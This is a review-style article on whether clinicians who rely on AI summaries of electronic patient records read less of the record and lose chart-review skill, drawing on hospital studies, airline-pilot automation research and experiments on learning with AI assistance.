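# Loss of chart-review skill among clinicians who rely on AI summaries

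## What chart review involves and what an AI summary changes

An electronic patient record is the file a hospital or clinic keeps on each patient, including notes by doctors, nurses and therapists, laboratory and imaging results, orders, medication lists, and letters from other hospitals. Chart review means finding, reading and reconciling this material to establish what is true of the patient now. Clinicians do it before an appointment, at the start of a shift, or in the few minutes before they see an unfamiliar patient in the emergency department. Hospitals have begun to give them AI summaries, which are digests of the record written by a large language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. The original material behind a summary is called the primary record.

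Clinicians who work from AI summaries may read less of the primary record, get worse at reading it, and then miss mistakes in the summaries. Assessing this risk requires understanding what chart review involves and why it is difficult.

### Why the record is hard to read

The obvious difficulty in chart review is the volume of notes. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes available to staff at 730,968 emergency visits in one large US health system. In 2006, the first year of its electronic record, the median patient arrived with 5 notes. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, about the length of a novel, and nearly one patient in five had a chart longer than *Moby Dick*. Some of that growth is just old notes accumulating, but the count also leaves out laboratory reports, radiology reports and anything from another hospital. Emergency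 physicians often take three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about twenty minutes for all of each patient's care. In practice, they do a "chart biopsy", a quick sampling of old notes.

Much of the text in a patient's record repeats earlier notes. For *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia searched 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of all the words (50.1%) were repeats. They attribute this to the software rather than to laziness, because it requires a new document for every visit and every author, and copying is the main way to keep an important fact in view. But mistakes are copied too, until there are too many copies to correct. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows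 in Acute Care Surgery*, an observer asks a trainee doctor whether the notes had already recorded the removal of a patient's feeding tube, and the trainee scrolls down to show that they had. The study lists this episode among the errors that copying forward contributes to.

Other facts are scattered. Record systems file notes by title and date, so a doctor may have to go through 30 physical therapy notes to reach the last primary care visit, in an example from *Usability Challenges in Electronic Health Records*. Medication lists are sometimes in a separate system. Hospitals whose software cannot exchange data still send each other faxes, which enter the record as scanned pages. *Salience of Medical Concepts of Inside Clinical Texts and Outside Medical Records* describes the worst case, in which staff skim these pages and miss important information.

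These problems have hurt patients. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (Powell, Sittig and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 88 investigations of late diagnoses at the US Department of Veterans Affairs in which information technology had played a part. In 14 of them, the necessary information was hard to find. Examples include findings buried in hundreds of scanned pages and outside records that arrived without an alert to the clinician. In one case, orders stayed active in one part of the record after staff had deactivated them in another.

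### The steps of chart review

Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, describe chart review as searching for, selecting and synthesising information to inform decisions. The process can be divided into six steps.

1. Decide what to look for. This depends on why the patient is here: a surgeon about to operate and a psychiatrist about to prescribe need different facts from the same file.
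2. Find it, which includes knowing where such a fact tends to end up.
3. Date it. The date on a note shows when somebody filed the note, and a sentence inside it may be months older.
4. Reconcile conflicts, by asking who was in a position to know and what happened afterwards.
5. Notice what is missing, such as a referral with no reply or a test that nobody repeated.
6. Form a picture of the patient that someone could act on.

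Few clinicians read a chart in order. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* cites a survey in which 49% of intensive-care clinicians said they spent a good deal of their chart review time reading "haphazardly". Clinicians also took shortcuts before AI. *Measuring the operational impact of digitized hospital records* describes a 2012 focus group of hospital doctors, several of whom looked first for the latest clinic letter and used it as a summary. In nearly half of their estimates, the letter contained 70 to 90% of the information they needed. One doctor, whose patients were all new referrals, estimated 25% or less.

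People vary in how well they review charts, and researchers can measure this skill. Holderried, Herrmann-Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Electronic charts do not facilitate the recognition of patient hazards*, gave fifth-year medical students half an hour with an invented chart that contained 12 planted hazards. Several hazards were omissions: a drug the patient needed but was not getting, a test nobody had ordered, and incomplete monitoring. The students found a median of 4 or 5 hazards, even though they had just attended a lecture on these patterns. The test, like real chart review, requires medical knowledge as well as reading, because a reader has to know that a drug is needed to notice that it is missing.

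### A blood thinner, stopped and restarted

A hypothetical 76-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. She takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent this. On 20 June she falls, hits her head and arrives in the emergency department too drowsy to answer questions. Her record contains the following.

| Date | Document | Wording on apixaban |
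|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Discharge summary after a bleeding stomach ulcer | "Apixaban held. Cardiology to decide on restart." |
| 28 March | Letter from a cardiologist at another hospital, faxed, scanned in on 2 April | "No further bleeding. Restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily." |
| 10 April, 6 May, 12 June | Primary care notes | "Apixaban held due to GI bleed." |
| 20 June | Hospital medication list | "Apixaban: held" |

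If she is taking apixaban, a bleed inside the skull is more likely and more dangerous, and she may need a drug to reverse apixaban's effect. If she is not taking it, the reversal drug would put her at risk of clots without helping her.

A careful reader starts from that question and finds "held" in five places. Three are the same sentence, which dates from the bleed in March, so they count as one observation. The newest note is therefore repeating some of the oldest information in the file. The discharge summary also left the decision to cardiology, so there should be a reply. The reader finds none in the typed notes and checks the scanned correspondence, which contains a letter written after the bleed by the person responsible for the decision. Nothing later in the record reverses it.

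Even so, the letter shows only what the cardiologist wanted. Pharmacy records of refills in April, May and June would make it likely that she takes the drug, and a call to her daughter might settle it. Until then, it is safest to assume that she took apixaban this morning. Even without AI, a hurried doctor who opened only the 12 June note would have concluded the opposite.

### What a summary takes in and puts out

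To make a summary, software sends a language model selected parts of the record and an instruction, called the prompt. The selection matters as much as the model. In 2024, UC San Diego tested a tool from Epic, a large supplier of record systems. It took in only discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes, so it left out faxed letters. The tool could handle 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and output combined, while the median chart in the count by Patterson and colleagues had 98,308 tokens, twelve times as many. The summary tool in a trial at UCLA has a limit of 24,000 characters or 30 notes, according to Syfrah, a site that lists clinical trials.

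Newer models can take in several hundred thousand tokens, enough for most whole charts, so the length limit mainly affects older tools. Someone still has to decide which kinds of document to include, and a text-only tool can't read a scanned page until other software converts it to text. A tool that received the whole chart might well find a letter that a doctor with five minutes to review the chart would not open.

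The AI tool produces a short prose summary, sometimes with links from statements to the passages they are said to rest on. Emén and colleagues tested a tool with such links, though its summaries came mainly from a physician. Clicking a link opens the original note beside the summary. This makes a doubtful statement quick to check, but it helps less with the woman on apixaban. A summary with the line "apixaban held after GI bleed" could link to the 12 June note, which would support it. The summary would not mention that the drug was restarted, so no link would lead to the note about the restart.

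That error is an omission, meaning that the summary leaves out something in the record that matters for care. A fabrication is a statement that the record does not support, such as a claim that her doctors had stopped apixaban "permanently". Wrong emphasis is harder to pin down. A summary might open with the bleed and the word "held" and mention the restart near the end, in a list of past cardiology visits. Each statement would have a source, but the reader would still get the wrong idea.

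Studies have found examples of all of these. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records, describes a summary that attributed an increased dose of diabetes medicine to worsening control of the disease. In the full record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the blood test for control had not yet been done. TechTarget reports on a study of AI-written discharge summaries in which the omissions included diagnostic uncertainty that was only partly conveyed and details that were mentioned but not emphasized enough.

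The San Diego test provides the most direct evidence of which errors clinicians notice. Before the hospital put the tool into use, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians to try it on recent patient records and received written comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. Praise was the most common (71 instances), followed by missing information (46), technical limits, chiefly the cap on length (27), confusing content (20), and hallucination or other false information (5). One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes the tool had summarised mentioned it. Another described the narrowing of a heart valve as "moderate" when, according to the physician's comment, the cardiologist had written "severe".

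The figures of 46 and 5 reflect only the errors that physicians noticed and wrote down, so they can't be read as a ratio of error rates. Nobody compared every summary with the whole record. Omissions are harder to notice than hallucinations, and any that a physician missed left no comment. The model was also the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Still, omissions probably are more common than hallucinations. Kahl and colleagues cite an evaluation over 450 notes with an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%, and the discharge summaries in TechTarget's report had frequent omissions, while only 2% had hallucinations. Physicians judged that 88% of those discharge summaries had no potential for harm, so many of the omissions are presumably trivial.

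AI summaries are also weak at showing conflicts within the record. Physicians rated the summaries in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* useful for chart review in 93.1% of ratings, but effective at revealing ambiguous or inconsistent information in only 62.1%. The central problem in the apixaban case is an inconsistency of this kind.

### Lost skill and lapsed attention

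Three terms for damage to skill recur in the medical literature. Berzin's *Lancet* comment, *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, uses "deskilling" to mean losing a skill, "never-skilling" to mean failing to achieve competence, and "mis-skilling" to mean adopting a tool's errors or bias. Greengrass (2026) makes the same distinctions in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*.

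In this case, a deskilled physician would once have noticed the identical sentences and looked for the letter, but after some years of working from summaries no longer does. A never-skilled trainee would be one who never learned that three copies count as one observation. Chen, Leung and Bajra (2026), in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, raise the possibility of never-skilling with software that drafts clinic notes, if trainees get it before they can write a note themselves. A mis-skilled trainee has seen many summaries built on the latest note and concludes that the latest note is always right.

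Automation bias differs from skill loss. It means accepting a tool's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. A doctor might write "not on a blood thinner" because the summary lists the drug as "held", even though the pharmacy refills on her screen show otherwise. She may be able to review a chart but not have done so this time. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, finds both ideas in the literature on physician deskilling, where some accounts describe skills that decline through disuse and others describe judgement distorted by too much trust in a machine.

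Researchers can distinguish automation bias from a lack of skill by switching the tool off and measuring unaided performance. A doctor whose attention lapsed will find the letter, while a deskilled doctor or a trainee who never learned to look will miss it. An experiment in which clinicians accept faulty summaries is therefore evidence of automation bias, but provides little evidence of lost skill unless the same people also work without the summary. The two can occur together, and a doctor who finds the primary record slow to read has one more reason to trust the summary.

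The worry about AI summaries can now be put as a chain of four links:

1. Less reading: clinicians who have a summary open less of the primary record.
2. Less skill: with less practice they get worse at chart review, or as trainees never become good at it.
3. Weaker checking: with less skill they are worse at verification, which means checking a summary against the primary record for omissions as well as for false statements.
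4. Weaker oversight: errors get past the physician, whom Kahl and colleagues describe as responsible for verifying the summary and liable for acting on a wrong one.

Each step in this argument could be wrong on its own. Clinicians might spend the time they save reading the documents that matter most, or they might keep the skill with much less practice than they get now. Checking a summary might depend more on time and suspicion than on skill at reading charts. And if summaries become accurate enough, weaker human checking may do patients very little harm.

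## How much clinicians still read when a summary is available

Most of the evidence on whether clinicians read less when they have a summary comes from comparing the minutes they spend in the record with and without one. One team asked clinicians whether they skip notes. Nobody seems to have published a count of the notes clinicians read.

### How widely clinicians use summaries

Epic says its chart-summary feature, Insights, is used more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the figure for November 2025. Epic doesn't define a use, so the count may include glances at summaries that appeared when a chart was opened. An Epic spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare, in *Epic's AI scribe goes live*, that 85% of the company's customers have deployed its generative AI, but that figure includes products for patients and for billing. Bruce (2026) reports in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's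 Epic integration* that ChatGPT for Healthcare now also connects to Epic.

Some hospitals have built their own tools, such as Stanford's ChatEHR, which answers typed questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stanford opened it to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and held 23,000 sessions, though only about 100 used it on a given day. Summaries were the most common request, at 30% of queries. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports 1,028 users over five months at a European university hospital, where more than half of the clinicians used the tool at least weekly.

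Clinicians don't always keep using a summary tool. In *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*, a physician's notes on the rollout of chart summaries at Hartford, Lin (2026) reports that outpatient use dropped quickly, while hospital teams were delighted with drafts of the hospital course (the account of what happened during a stay). Clinicians who stopped opening the summaries presumably read the record much as they did before.

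### Time spent in the record

The most direct measurement comes from *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025), a study at NYU Langone Health in New York. In November 2024, the team gave 22 volunteer outpatient clinicians Epic's tool, which showed a summary when they opened a chart before a visit. The team used Epic's data to compare time spent in chart review from August to October with time spent from December to February. Five clinicians saw too few patients to have complete data, which left 17.

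| Clinicians | Review time per visit before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 slower reviewers (above 3.4 minutes at the start) | 5:58 | 5:09 | 49 seconds less |
| 11 faster reviewers | 1:57 | 1:56 | 1 second less |
| All 17 | 3:22 | 3:04 | 18 seconds less |

The overall fall of 18 seconds was not statistically significant (P = .22), and nearly all of it came from the six slower reviewers. The other eleven handled about three quarters of the visits and hardly changed. The gap between the two groups was significant (P = .03), but the tool may not have caused it. A clinician who was unusually slow in the autumn, perhaps because of a run of complicated patients, would probably have sped up by winter even without the tool (regression to the mean). Silberlust and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group to rule this out.

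Six of the 17 clinicians took longer with the tool than without it. Silberlust and colleagues suggest that they may have been waiting for summaries, deciding whether to believe them, or finding that the content did not suit their needs. The second explanation would be good news, because a clinician who doubts a summary may go back to the notes.

One survey question asked about reading. After a month with the tool, 5 of the 22 clinicians (22.7%) said they sometimes skipped full-length notes because of the summary. This is the best direct evidence for the first link, but it is limited. The respondents were volunteers who had joined digital projects before, and "sometimes" could mean once a week or ten times a day. Silberlust and colleagues also did not record seniority, so the five could have been experienced doctors who knew which notes were safe to skip, or newer ones who did not.

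Clinicians could also rate each summary as they used it, and they rated 444. They called 269 (60.6%) useful and accurate. They marked 86 (19.3%) as too short or missing something important, 80 (18.0%) as too long or partly irrelevant, 44 (9.9%) as slow to appear, 15 (3.4%) as confusing and 13 (2.9%) as inaccurate or made up. One summary incorrectly described a patient as not on a blood thinner, an error like the one in the apixaban example. Clinicians who report such errors either looked at more than the summary or already knew the patient. But several of the reported inaccuracies turned out to be correct information that the clinicians had overlooked.

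A randomised trial at Duke University found a much larger saving. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, a tool that searches the whole record and cites a source for each claim in its answer. The 20 participants were seven senior physicians, three trainees, three nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and seven other clinical staff. Each reviewed ten real charts of patients they did not know for tasks such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They did five cases with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. The senior physicians who had set the cases scored the results without knowing which method had produced them.

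The average time per case fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, including the time to type the request and wait for an answer. Participants also rated their workload lower, at 24.1 out of 100 compared with 32.8. Effort and mental demand fell most, while frustration barely changed. Accuracy and relevance were no worse than with the record alone, and completeness was 0.84 points higher on a ten-point scale. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a similar result on a smaller scale, that physicians who relied on its source-linked summaries of heart failure patients often finished sooner without losing accuracy.

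The Duke and NYU results are compatible. Participants in the Duke study did ten-minute tasks on the charts of patients they didn't know, where most of the work is searching. A clinic visit often involves a familiar patient and a quick look at the latest notes, so a summary can save less time.

Despite the good scores, Scout's users rated their own performance slightly lower than when they had worked from the record (by 4.8 points out of 100). Gao and colleagues suggest that people who find the facts themselves become familiar with the source material and so feel surer of the result. That would fit with Scout's users having read less of the chart, but the lower ratings could also reflect unease with a new tool.

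How much unread text matters depends partly on how often the tool is wrong, and automated estimates of its error rate can be misleading. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, compare 70 of Scout's outputs with the charts, and it flagged 51 claims as errors. When people checked the outputs for five patients by hand, they found that the chart supported 11 of the 17 claims flagged there. Two of the other six were true but lacked a proper citation. The genuine errors included old information that a newer document contradicted, the type of mistake that would hurt the woman on apixaban. Shah and colleagues estimated that ChatEHR's summaries contain an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, but they used a similar automated method, so that figure may be too high. Neither figure includes omissions.

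### Time saved and time felt

Clinicians' own estimates of the time they save are a poor guide. The best example involves discharge summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors about a hospital stay. Writing one normally requires going back through the notes. Language models can now draft the hospital course (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*). The Stanford study that TechTarget reported on measured how long physicians took with such drafts.

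*Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026, describes eleven physicians on a unit without trainees who received a new AI-drafted discharge summary for each of their patients every day for ten weeks in 2025. They used 57% of the drafts at discharge. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the physicians believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary. TechTarget reports that nearly a third estimated they saved more than fifteen minutes.

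In the record system's logs, the typical time per summary fell from 10.7 minutes before the pilot to 7.8 minutes during it, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .13). A saving of fifteen minutes would be longer than the whole task typically took before the pilot. TechTarget describes the 2.9 minutes as an average saving, but the researchers' conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, gives it as the upper end. Only seven physicians had earlier data to compare, of whom five saved up to 2.9 minutes and two took up to 1.5 minutes longer.

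The Stanford researchers think revising a draft felt like less work than writing one from scratch, and the physicians reported less burnout. April Liang, a physician and one of the researchers, said the drafts saved her little time but helped with patients she had met only shortly before they went home. One draft highlighted anaemia that had little to do with the patient's admission but that the primary care team needed to know about.

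### Why minutes are a poor measure of reading

The total time a clinician spends reviewing a chart doesn't show which documents were read. Suppose a doctor used to spend three minutes before each visit on the last three notes. Now she spends one minute on the summary and two on the latest note, and no longer opens the other two. A colleague also spends three minutes, but after a minute with the summary he sees that the patient has a cardiologist at another hospital, and he uses the remaining two to find and read the faxed letter, which is the most important document in the file.

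The NYU figures for chart-review time presumably include the time clinicians spent reading the summary, or waiting for it, because it appeared in the part of Epic where they do chart review. Review time fell by 18 seconds, but if a typical summary took half a minute to read, the time left for the notes fell by 48 seconds.

The Stanford logs may leave out some reading in a different way, because they measured time spent in the discharge summary. A physician who no longer had to reread a week of progress notes might save several minutes that never appeared in that figure. If so, the physicians' estimates were less wrong than they look, and the drafts replaced more reading than the 2.9 minutes suggests.

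Some claims about time are not based on measurements. Shah and colleagues value ChatEHR's time savings at about $2.2 million a year by assuming that each query saves ten minutes of searching the chart, which is about three times as long as the average NYU clinician spent on the whole review.

### Whether clinicians open the originals

Better data should be easy to get. Record systems keep audit logs of which notes each user opened and when. Researchers could use these logs to tell the doctor who stopped at the latest note from the colleague who found the letter, and to check whether clinicians with summaries open fewer notes overall or just fewer of the repetitive ones.

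No published study appears to have used audit logs in this way or reported how often clinicians click on source links in routine care. Gao and colleagues told participants to verify their work, through Scout's citations or in the record, but do not report how many citations the participants opened. Stanford stresses the need to verify answers in its training video for ChatEHR, but Shah and colleagues report only how many sessions people held, not how many of those sessions led users to check the notes. About 75% of the sessions consisted of a single question and answer, and those users may or may not have opened the original note afterwards. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* compared AI summaries with physicians' own, but could not analyse which notes the physicians had used because nobody had tracked what they opened.

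One item on the NYU feedback form comes close to measuring how much clinicians still read. It let them report that a summary's references did not match its contents, and they reported this for none of the 444 summaries. This may be because the references were accurate or because few clinicians followed them.

There are practical reasons to expect clinicians to click few source links. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman point out that a link to a whole document often leaves the clinician to search a long note for the relevant line. They built an interface that lets clinicians click a sentence in the summary to see the matching sentence in the original. This removes most of the searching, but clinicians who check could then see only one sentence of a note they would once have read in full.

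The clearest case of AI replacing chart review comes from screening. One of Stanford's automated tools screens for patients who could move to a less intensive unit. Shah and colleagues estimate that it spares staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day, or roughly four hours of work. Case managers, who arrange transfers and services, did this review, and they were checking only for eligibility. This example shows that a hospital will let software take over reading when the question is specific enough, but a doctor preparing to treat a patient has a broader question and more reason to read further in the chart.

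Two randomised trials could produce better evidence. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* assigns 284 outpatient physicians to either Epic's summaries or usual care for 90 days, and no results seem to have appeared yet. Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden* lists another trial, which compares a different summary tool with usual chart review. Both trials have a control group, which the NYU pilot lacked. If the investigators also extracted the audit logs, they could compare which notes each group opened.

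### Compared with hurried reading

A sceptic might argue that clinicians read little of the chart even before AI summaries. The eleven faster NYU clinicians spent 1 minute 57 seconds per visit on chart review before they had any AI. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 500 words, less than 1% of the median emergency patient's chart as counted by Patterson and colleagues. The national average is higher, at over five minutes per patient in an analysis of 100 million visits cited by Kahl and colleagues, but that is still only enough time to read a few notes. On this view, a summary should be compared with a rushed skim of the chart.

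This seems right for the current patient. Skimming the record also misses things, as the overlooked facts at NYU and the anaemia at Stanford show. Scout's users produced more complete work than people who searched the record by hand. A doctor who reads a summary and one well-chosen note may well know more than she would after two minutes of scrolling.

The objection is weaker for skill. A doctor with two minutes and 300 notes has to decide which ones to open, and sometimes learns that she chose badly. With a summary, she makes much less of that choice herself, even if she spends just as long in the chart. So the faster clinicians, whose times barely changed, may still have lost some practice at finding information.

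The slower clinicians spent almost six minutes per visit reading charts before the pilot, and they were the only group whose time fell noticeably. They may have had the most complicated patients, been the most thorough, or still been learning to navigate a chart. Reading less would matter most if they were still learning, because they would lose practice they needed.

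## How chart-reading skill is learned and how it fades

Reading fewer notes does lasting harm only if chart review is a skill that people learn through practice and lose without it. No study seems to have tracked this skill in the same clinicians over months or years, with or without AI. The evidence comes mostly from airline pilots, programmers and students, whose tasks only partly resemble chart review.

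### What practice teaches

Holderried and colleagues' tests of medical students showed that reading a chart takes more than knowing what to look for. Practice teaches doctors, among other things, where to find facts. After a year in one hospital, a doctor may know that outside letters arrive as scans, that the pharmacist's admission note is more reliable than the medication list, and that one clinic's notes always repeat last year's plan. Medical schools can't teach most of this, and some of it is useless in a hospital with different software.

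Practice also builds what researchers in medical education call illness scripts, which are remembered outlines of who gets a disease, how it usually unfolds and what doctors do about it. With a script, a reader knows what to expect before she opens the record. An experienced reader of the apixaban chart expects to find a decision on restarting the drug by June and looks for it. A trainee without the script reads "held" and doesn't notice that the decision is missing. Doctors also learn scripts from treating patients, so a doctor who reads fewer notes would probably remember her scripts longer than she remembers where things are filed in the chart.

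People also tend to remember information better when they work it out than when they are given it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In the standard experiment, participants who complete a word from a clue remember it better than those who read the finished word. By the same logic, a doctor who pieced together the apixaban story from three documents should remember it better that evening than one who read it in a summary. The first doctor may also remember where she found the letter. A patient's record is much more complicated than a word list, though, so the effect could be larger or smaller there.

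Doctors learn little from reading charts repeatedly if they never find out when they were wrong. *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer* (Cline, 2026) summarises the theory of deliberate practice, in which people become experts by attempting tasks beyond their current ability, getting immediate feedback and correcting their mistakes. For example, a senior lawyer marks up a junior lawyer's memo and the junior revises it. Chart review provides feedback less reliably. A senior doctor might ask on the ward round who stopped a patient's apixaban, but a doctor who misses a letter in the chart may never learn that it existed. So some of the reading that summaries replace was poor practice anyway. A summary could provide the missing feedback if the doctor read the chart first and then compared the two, but a doctor who opens the summary first gets an answer before trying to find one.

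### Why cognitive skills may fade faster

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a classic 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps they had done, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising that something was abnormal.

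Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike, which people learn by repetition and rarely lose, whereas a cognitive skill requires them to stop and think about the situation and their past experience. Manual skills probably also last longer because manual tasks come with prompts. A pilot who drifts off her heading sees the needle move and corrects her course, but a doctor has to remember to check whether a cardiologist ever replied, because nothing on the screen prompts her to.

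Chart review is almost entirely cognitive. Noticing a missing reply is much more like keeping track of an aircraft's position than holding it level. Clinicians with AI summaries still do some reading, so they are more like today's airline pilots, who work every week but leave much of the task to a machine, than like the pilots in 1971, who stopped flying.

### Airline pilots without their automation

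On a modern airliner, the autopilot works the controls, and a flight management computer follows the route the crew entered before departure. Another system warns the crew when an instrument fails. Casner and colleagues had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging 17,844 flight hours, fly a simulator for about five hours with different parts of this automation switched off. A second pilot in the cockpit did routine jobs on request but gave no advice.

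To test manual skill, the team compared flying on autopilot with flying by hand, both with and without a display that told the pilots how to steer. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they practised at least sometimes with all of these aids off, but the group still did fairly well. During the arrival phase, pilots flying by hand without the display strayed more than ten knots from their assigned speed in 7 of 48 assignments, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. The amount of automation made no significant difference in that phase.

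Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, an older method they had all learned but not practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But only one completed the flight without a significant navigation error.

| Error when navigating without the computer | Pilots (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 |
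| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Did not set the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 |
| Descended below the published minimum altitude | 3 |

Four pilots missed a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Pilots made the serious errors when they didn't go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

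The team also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but they didn't always investigate. When one altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, five pilots did not compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Seven of the eleven who did compare them also strayed that far. The equivalent in chart review would be a doctor who finds it odd that nobody restarted the apixaban but still copies "held" into her note.

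About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their navigation skills depends on whether they follow along while the computer navigates. If this is also true of charts, a clinician who reads the summary with the notes open beside it might need much less unaided practice. But a simpler explanation for the correlation is that people who weren't concentrating that day made more mistakes.

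The study's main weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so Casner and colleagues infer a decline from the pilots' earlier training and their poor results in the study. The pilots had mastered manual flying early in their careers, and Casner and colleagues warn that the findings on manual skill may not apply to people who do less manual flying in training. The study is therefore weak evidence about trainees who have AI summaries from their first day.

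### A simple model of practice and forgetting

A simple equation shows how much could depend on the number of charts a clinician still reads. Let S be her skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (as good as anyone gets). Let P be the number of charts she reads without a summary each week, a how much she learns from each, and d how fast she forgets. Then:

**Change in skill per week = aP(1 − S) − dS**

The first term is learning, which slows as she approaches 1 because she has less left to learn. The second is forgetting, which grows with the amount she has to forget. Her skill stops changing when the two are equal, at

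**S = aP / (aP + d)**

Suppose a = 0.002 and d = 0.005. An expert who reads 20 charts a week settles at a skill of 0.89. If she then gets a summary tool and reads only 4 charts a week, she forgets 0.0044 in the first week and learns back 0.0009. The net loss is less than half a percent of the scale, too small to notice, but she keeps losing skill for years. The table compares her with a beginner who starts at 0.

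| Charts a week | Skill settles at | Beginner after 1 year | Beginner after 3 years (156 weeks) | Expert after 1 year | Expert after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

At 4 charts a week, the expert still has most of her skill after a year, while the beginner has less than half of what he would have had at 20 charts a week. By three years their skill levels are fairly close, because in this model early training eventually wears off completely. The model is probably too pessimistic about experts, since people usually relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it.

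The parameters are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If people forgot at a fifth of that rate (d = 0.001), 4 charts a week would keep the expert at 0.89. The final level depends on the ratio d/a, the number of charts a week at which skill settles at one half. In the table it is 2.5. If the true ratio is 0.1, clinicians can give up most of their chart reading with little loss of skill, and if it is 20, even today's clinicians are badly out of practice.

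To estimate it, researchers would have to test the same clinicians several times with the summary switched off, on charts whose important facts the researchers already knew. Audit logs could supply P. Researchers could estimate d by testing clinicians returning from research posts or parental leave, who have read few or no charts for months.

The table assumes that a clinician learns nothing from a chart she reads with a summary, so researchers would also have to find out how much she does learn. Suppose she reads 4 charts a week alone and 16 with a summary, and learns half as much from each chart with a summary. She then learns as much as she would from reading 12 charts a week alone, and her skill settles at 0.83, not far below where it started. If she learned more with AI than without it, her skill would improve. Several recent experiments have measured how much people learn from a task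 when AI helps them, but none used charts.

### Learning with AI assistance

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to write two short programs with a Python library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code on request. This group finished about two minutes faster than the other, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had the assistant averaged 50%, and the other group averaged 67%.

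The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the programming skill closest to verification. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. This fits the theory of deliberate practice, since a program that crashes gives immediate feedback. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. So even experienced people can learn less about something new when AI does the work.

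Some of the engineers who used AI scored as well as those who worked without it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked it to fix or check code repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
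| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions, but the pattern is plausible. A clinician could use a chart tool similarly by asking why the drug was stopped and who was supposed to decide whether to restart it, then opening the notes. A summary that appears automatically when she opens the chart is closer to having the assistant write everything.

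Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In each experiment, about half the participants, chosen at random, worked on problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI |
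|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

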